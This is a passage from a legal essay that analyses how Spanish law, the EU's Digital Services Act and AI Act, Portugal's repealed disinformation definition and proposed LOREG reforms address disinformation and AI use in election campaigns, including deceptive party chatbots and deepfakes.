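The rule on anonymous authors follows a 1993 judgment on letters to the editor. A newspaper had printed a defamatory letter without checking who wrote it, and the Constitutional Court held its editor responsible, because otherwise nobody would answer for anonymous attacks on a person's honour. The analogy with platforms is imperfect, since an editor chooses each letter before printing it, whereas a platform receives enormous numbers of posts. It is stronger where the platform's system has recommended the post.

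By insisting on a court ruling, she answers Tudela's question about who decides and responds to a conflict in the case law. In one case, Spanish courts held a website liable for ignoring a councillor's two requests to remove an anonymous insult, even though no court had yet ruled on it. In another, the Supreme Court held that only a judge may order the blocking of a web page when freedom of expression is at stake. But official campaigns in Spain last fifteen days, and even a fast court may rule after the vote. The proposal also fits badly with EU law, under which a sufficiently clear notice from a user can give a platform knowledge of illegal content and so end its immunity.

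The ban on filtering candidates has a different problem because every feed must put posts in some order, and even a platform that boosted all candidates equally would still be selecting. Sáenz Royo could address this by proposing a ban on political bias in the ranking instead, which is closer to her stated aim, but someone would then have to measure the bias.

Rectification is the least intrusive of Sáenz Royo's remedies. In December 2024 the government approved the start of work on a similar draft law, covering influencers as well as the media. Rectification would suit the reporter's mistake well. It would do little against the 5,000 accounts, because her text has the platform pass the request to a media outlet or an influential user, and the invented people behind the accounts are neither. The story about pensions also doesn't name anyone who could demand a reply.

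### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms make decisions and, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the risks their systems create. It contains no general ban on false statements.

A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons. Larger companies must also let the user complain internally and take the dispute to an out-of-court body. All but the smallest platforms must disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations. Very large platforms must also offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. They must assess how their services may harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation, reduce those risks, and submit to independent audits. If these rules had applied in 2021, Vox would have had a right to reasons and an appeal, but not necessarily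 to get its account back.

The DSA does much of what Presno Linera's objective dimension requires, since the legislator protects a freedom against private power before anyone sues. Cotino considers the approach fairly sound because governments neither direct content nor judge it. Mario Hernández Ramos is more wary of the EU's role. He agrees that rights must be able to bind the technology giants, and thinks only large international organisations can stand up to them. But he asks how far the EU may use its powers over the market to regulate freedom of information in place of its member states.

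Under the DSA, platforms may still have to judge whether posts are true. A platform told to reduce risks to public debate may decide to demote lawful but misleading posts, and its staff or software must then identify them. The jurist Víctor Vázquez Alonso, whom Sáenz Royo quotes, warns that states can in this way use companies to censor what no public authority could ban.

Enforcement has been slow compared with the pace of elections. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation. On 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's election was annulled, it opened a case against TikTok over election risks, including the manipulation of its recommendation system and its handling of political advertising. It had not decided that case when Romanians voted again in May 2025. The first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros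 against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data, none of which depended on whether any post was true.

### Portugal's attempt to define disinformation

Portugal tried to define disinformation in binding law. Article 6 of its 2021 digital rights charter, which Presno Linera contrasts with Spain's non-binding one, defined it as a demonstrably false or misleading narrative created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public deliberately. The narrative also had to be capable of causing public harm, for instance by threatening democratic processes. Mere errors, satire and parody did not count. Citizens could complain to the media regulator, and the state was to support fact-checkers and encourage "quality seals" for trustworthy outlets.

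The definition was fairly careful. It covered the invented pensions story but not the reporter who made a mistake, though unlike Tudela's it did not require an organised campaign. Critics still thought it could lead to censorship, and the president asked the Constitutional Court to review the article. In August 2022, before any ruling, parliament passed Law 15/2022, which repealed the definition, the complaints procedure and the provisions on fact-checkers and seals. This essentially left only the state's duty to carry out the European plan against disinformation.

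Presno Linera finished his article before the repeal. He quotes the charter's provisions on algorithmic decisions, location data and open data, but not article 6. Parliament withdrew the rules that had involved public bodies in judging what was true, but kept article 9 on algorithmic decisions. The repeal therefore limits his argument for binding law without overturning it.

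## What European and Spanish law demands of AI in elections

In his survey answer on democracy, Presno Linera relies on two rules of the AI Act, the EU regulation that bans some AI practices and sets duties for others according to risk. Article 5.1.a bans manipulative systems. Annex III classifies systems meant to influence voting as high-risk, so companies and campaigns must meet certain duties to offer or use them. He welcomes both rules but still thinks Spain should write its own into the LOREG, its general electoral law.

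### The ban on manipulative systems

Presno Linera quotes the ban in full and writes that it can operate during elections, but he does not test it on a case. It applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to change substantially how a person or a group behaves.
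3. The technique appreciably weakens their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes considerable harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a party's chatbot tells supporters of a rival that voting in their district has moved to Monday, and some of them miss the election. All four conditions seem to hold, since these people lost their vote through deception. If the chatbot instead wins them over with an invented crime statistic, they still vote as they wish at that moment. The first three conditions may still hold, but it is much less clear who has suffered considerable harm.

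Recital 29 of the Act gives effects on health and financial interests as the main examples of harm. The list is open, so a court could add the loss of a free choice. Presno Linera's theory would support this, because he holds that people lose part of a fundamental right when someone secretly narrows their options. He does not draw this conclusion himself, and without it the ban covers few campaigns.

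The AI Act's ban on manipulation was even narrower in the first draft. *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* (Presno Linera, 2023), written while the Act was still under negotiation, sets out the changes. The European Commission's 2021 text covered subliminal techniques and required physical or psychological harm. In June 2023 the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques and required only significant harm. A voter who believed a false statistic could hardly have relied on the earlier wording.

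### Systems meant to influence a vote

The high-risk class covers AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, whether or not they deceive or harm anyone. It excludes systems whose output does not reach people directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's administration and logistics. A maker can also have its system excluded by showing that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles individuals, as microtargeting tools generally do.

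According to Presno Linera, a system in this class must be sufficiently transparent, record events automatically throughout its life, allow people to supervise it effectively, and be accurate, robust and secure. If a party's chatbot started giving false polling dates, the records would show when it began, and somebody would have to be able to stop it.

These duties come from product-safety law and are best suited to products that malfunction. A chatbot that works as the party wants and sways thousands of voters with one-sided but accurate arguments could still meet all these duties.

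The last duty on his list is a prior assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. He presents it as a consequence of high-risk status, but article 27 imposes it only on public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A Spanish party is a private association, and its campaigning would probably not count as a public service, because the Act's examples are services like education, health care and housing. A lawyer could argue that it does count, since the Constitution gives parties a role in forming the popular will.

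This is a gap in his account, because assessing systems before anyone uses them is one of the three tasks he derives from the objective dimension of rights. Two other duties partly fill the gap. The system's maker must manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and a party that processes political opinions on a large scale must assess the impact on data protection.

### Four examples

A party might build a chatbot on a general-purpose model to argue with undecided voters. The chatbot would be high-risk because voters talk to it directly and its purpose is to win their votes. Under article 25, anyone who turns a general system to a high-risk purpose takes on the maker's duties, so the party would have to handle the paperwork, which would be hard for a small party. Under article 50, voters must also be told that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The ban does not cover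 honest persuasion, or mere inaccuracy, which is not a deliberately deceptive technique. But a party that trained its chatbot to persuade, knowing that this made it less truthful, would come close to using one.

A canvassing planner, which lists the streets volunteers should visit, falls under the exception because only campaign staff see its output. If it marks a district as not worth visiting, several thousand people hear nothing from that party. Presno Linera worries about this kind of narrowing, which the exception allows. It is less clear that the exception applies if the planner also writes a script for each household, because voters then hear the system's words from a volunteer. If the planner infers residents' political views, data-protection law also applies.

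A faked recording in which a candidate admits to buying votes fits the ban better than most chatbots do, because it is deceptive and harms an identifiable person. An authority would still have to show that it was likely to change people's decisions. The voice-cloning program is not high-risk if its maker sells it for general use. Article 50 requires whoever makes such a recording with AI to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for evident satire. But this duty does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity or those who only pass the recording on, and people who want to deceive will not label their recordings as fake.

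A platform's general recommendation system ranks posts to keep users watching, not to influence votes, so it falls outside the high-risk class whatever its effects. Parliament's 2023 amendments would have classed the recommendation systems of the largest social networks as high-risk, but the final Act does not. The Spanish government's presentation for the public, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026), lists content recommendation under minimal risk and "free use". The DSA still applies to the platform, but the high-risk rule does not cover the kind of AI that probably mattered most in Romania unless a company deliberately adjusts its ranking to favour a candidate.

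### What applied in December 2026

Presno Linera wrote his answer when the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, has since postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and sets two new start dates. The earlier one applies to election systems because they are in Annex III. The later one, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

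| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative systems (article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| EU regulation on political advertising | 10 October 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes (article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for election systems | 2 December 2027 |

In December 2026, the records, human supervision and other safeguards that he lists were not yet binding on election systems. They will not be binding in Spain's municipal elections of May 2027 either, or in the next general election if the present Congress serves its full term, which ends that summer. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will mostly stay exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so campaigns have a reason to buy early.

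### His verdict on the Act and the convention

In 2023 Presno Linera broadly supported the draft. It imposed stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, which he saw as an application of the precautionary principle. He doubted that governments would accept Parliament's strictest bans, on live facial recognition in public places and on predictive policing. He was right, since the final Act lets police use live facial recognition in some cases and bans only some predictive policing.

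By 2025 he was less enthusiastic about the Act. He still found its treatment of high-risk systems reasonable, but called the section on bans "somewhat disappointing". In his view that section sometimes puts security policy, or the wish not to slow European technology, ahead of rights. The ban on systems that infer emotions covers only workplaces and schools, and even there with qualifications. Companies may export systems that the EU forbids at home. He also counts 356 uses of the word "market" in the Act against 96 of "fundamental rights". The export rule supports his criticism better than this count, which proves little because a law on products has to keep using phrases like "placing on the market".

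None of these complaints concerns elections. He doesn't mention the two weaknesses that matter most for elections: the ban's requirement of harm and the absence of recommendation systems from the high-risk class.

In the same survey, Francisco Balaguer defends the market approach. He accepts that the EU protects rights only as part of regulating its market, but thinks this gives the Act its practical force, since companies that want European customers must comply. Mario Hernández Ramos replies, in effect, that rules for a market cannot deal with everything AI does to democracy. He looks to the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that states outside Europe may also join.

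Presno Linera reads the convention as a set of "optimisation mandates", which states can fulfil to different degrees. It sets goals and lets states choose the means. He describes the duty behind the objective dimension of rights in almost the same words. His answer quotes article 4, on human rights in general, but article 5 is closer to his subject. It calls on states to protect their democratic processes, including fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. This is closer to his worry about narrowed choice than anything in the AI Act.

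In *Inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales*, the separately published text of his survey answers, Cotino Hueso (2025) thinks the convention may have more symbolic than legal value. He writes that the convention supplies the lyrics and the AI Act the prose. A voter could hardly use article 5 of the convention to win a case against a party, but the article gives a state that has ratified the convention a good reason to legislate.

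### A Spanish law on AI in campaigns

Presno Linera's own proposal, made in one sentence of his survey answer, is to amend the LOREG to settle, among other things, which AI practices are allowed in campaigns, which are infringements or electoral crimes, and what powers the electoral boards have to secure transparency, objectivity and equality. Article 8 of the LOREG already makes these three aims the purpose of the electoral administration, and he wants to give the boards the means to achieve them.

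The strongest argument for reform is the gap left when the Constitutional Court, in judgment 76/2019, struck down the rule on parties' collection of political opinions. The Court objected that the rule lacked guarantees and that parliament had not specified the public interest behind the collection or the limits on the processing. Other parts of the same LOREG article remain in force, including one that lets parties use personal data from websites and other public sources for their political activities during an election period. A campaign can therefore gather what people post about themselves, but the LOREG has no proper rules on inferring their politics from it. Cotino Hueso considers this serious neglect, especially the failure to give the electoral boards powers.

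The electoral boards have long had to improvise. UNED's slides show that before parliament added that article, the Central Electoral Board worked from its own instructions, a 2007 one on new technologies as a means of propaganda and a 2011 one on campaigning before the official start.

EU law now provides many of the guarantees for paid political messages that were missing in 2019. Regulation 2024/900 requires a paid political advertisement to carry a label and to show who paid for it and whether it was targeted. A sponsor may target people online only with data those people provided themselves, and only with their explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, even with consent. The sponsor must also disclose whether an AI system helped to select the audience.

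Google and Meta, the largest sellers of online advertising, responded to the regulation by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025. Voters on their services now see fewer targeted advertisements, which Presno Linera would probably welcome. But new parties have lost a cheap and lawful way to introduce themselves, while parties with large followings can still reach their followers for free. Campaigns also have more reason to rely on unpaid posts, volunteers and the platforms' ranking systems, where the regulation has much less effect. A rule meant to protect voters' choice can therefore also reduce what they hear about, and a Spanish law would have to take account of that.

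EU law limits what Spain can do. According to recital 1 of the AI Act, member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act allows it, and the advertising regulation prevents them from adding their own transparency rules. A Spanish list of permitted and forbidden AI tools could therefore conflict with EU law. The Spanish parliament would run less risk of this by regulating how candidates and parties behave in a campaign, whatever tools they use, and what the electoral boards can do about it.

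### Offences and the risk to speech

Presno Linera does not say which practices should be crimes, though some already are. Someone who fakes a recording of a candidate confessing to a crime has probably committed *calumnia*, the offence of falsely accusing someone of a crime, and the LOREG calls for the upper range of any prison sentence when this happens in a campaign. A new offence would fill a gap for calls that use a cloned voice to send voters to the polls on the wrong day, because the LOREG's offences of influencing voters mainly involve bribery, violence and intimidation, and such a caller uses none of these.

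Much depends on how precisely parliament words the offence. It could punish anyone who knowingly gives voters false information about when, where or how to vote. A campaign worker can understand that rule and a judge can apply it. Under an offence of "manipulating voters with AI", the worker couldn't be sure whether an emotional slogan written with a chatbot's help was illegal, and cautious people would stay silent. González Martínez (2024), in *Vulnerabilidade dos procesos electorais ante o mal uso da intelixencia artificial*, doubts that Spain's electoral system is ready for deepfakes and algorithmic targeting, but warns that an absolute duty to tell the truth would come close to censorship. Balaguer would keep criminal law for extreme cases, such as subliminal propaganda in elections.

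Rubio, Alvim and Monteiro consider overregulation as dangerous as passivity. In *Inteligencia artificial y campañas electorales algorítmicas*, they mention that Brazil has banned the use of AI to produce materially deceptive campaign messages. They also note that most rules so far address visible uses of AI, such as fake videos and automated calls, and neglect the systems that select which messages people see. A Spanish reform limited to deepfakes would repeat that mistake and fail to address what worries Presno Linera most.

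### Who would enforce it

Parliament has had bills before it that could have included his proposal. In July 2025 it published a government bill to amend the LOREG, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica por la que se modifica la Ley Orgánica* (2025). The preamble refers to an exponential increase in disinformation campaigns, but the bill contains nothing on AI. It only makes election debates compulsory on public media and requires pollsters to publish their anonymised raw data.

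A second bill applies the AI Act in Spain. Its March 2025 draft put the Central Electoral Board in charge of supervising AI in elections, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). On 26 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU's deadline for naming supervisors, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced that the cabinet had approved the bill for submission to Congress. The preamble of the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) assigns supervision of AI in border control and biometrics to the data protection agency, in justice to the judges' governing council, and in everything else to AESIA, the Spanish agency for supervising AI. On that wording, AESIA would also supervise AI systems used in elections.

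Presno Linera approves of specialised AI authorities, and AESIA knows more about software than an electoral board does. But AESIA is attached to a ministry, and his 2023 study notes that its statute provides for its "technical independence". The Central Electoral Board consists of eight Supreme Court judges and five professors. An opposition party under investigation for its chatbot during a campaign would surely prefer to answer to the Board. The bill's own preamble states that supervisors in the field of democracy need special independence. The 2025 draft was closer to what he proposes, and parliament could still let the Board decide with AESIA's technical help.

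The fines are large enough to matter. According to the government's presentation, the maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of turnover for banned practices, and 15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties. Parliament's 2023 version had gone up to 40 million and 20 million. Speed is a bigger problem, because a fine imposed two years after a fifteen-day campaign doesn't help the people who voted. Presno Linera thinks the existing court procedures are sufficient if judges learn more about AI, which seems optimistic for disputes that need settling within days. Cotino Hueso adds that the main platforms are outside the EU's territory, and that enforcing the rules against them may become a political contest with the United States. An electoral board with new powers could order a Spanish party to withdraw a faked recording overnight, but would have much less control over a foreign network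 that kept recommending it.
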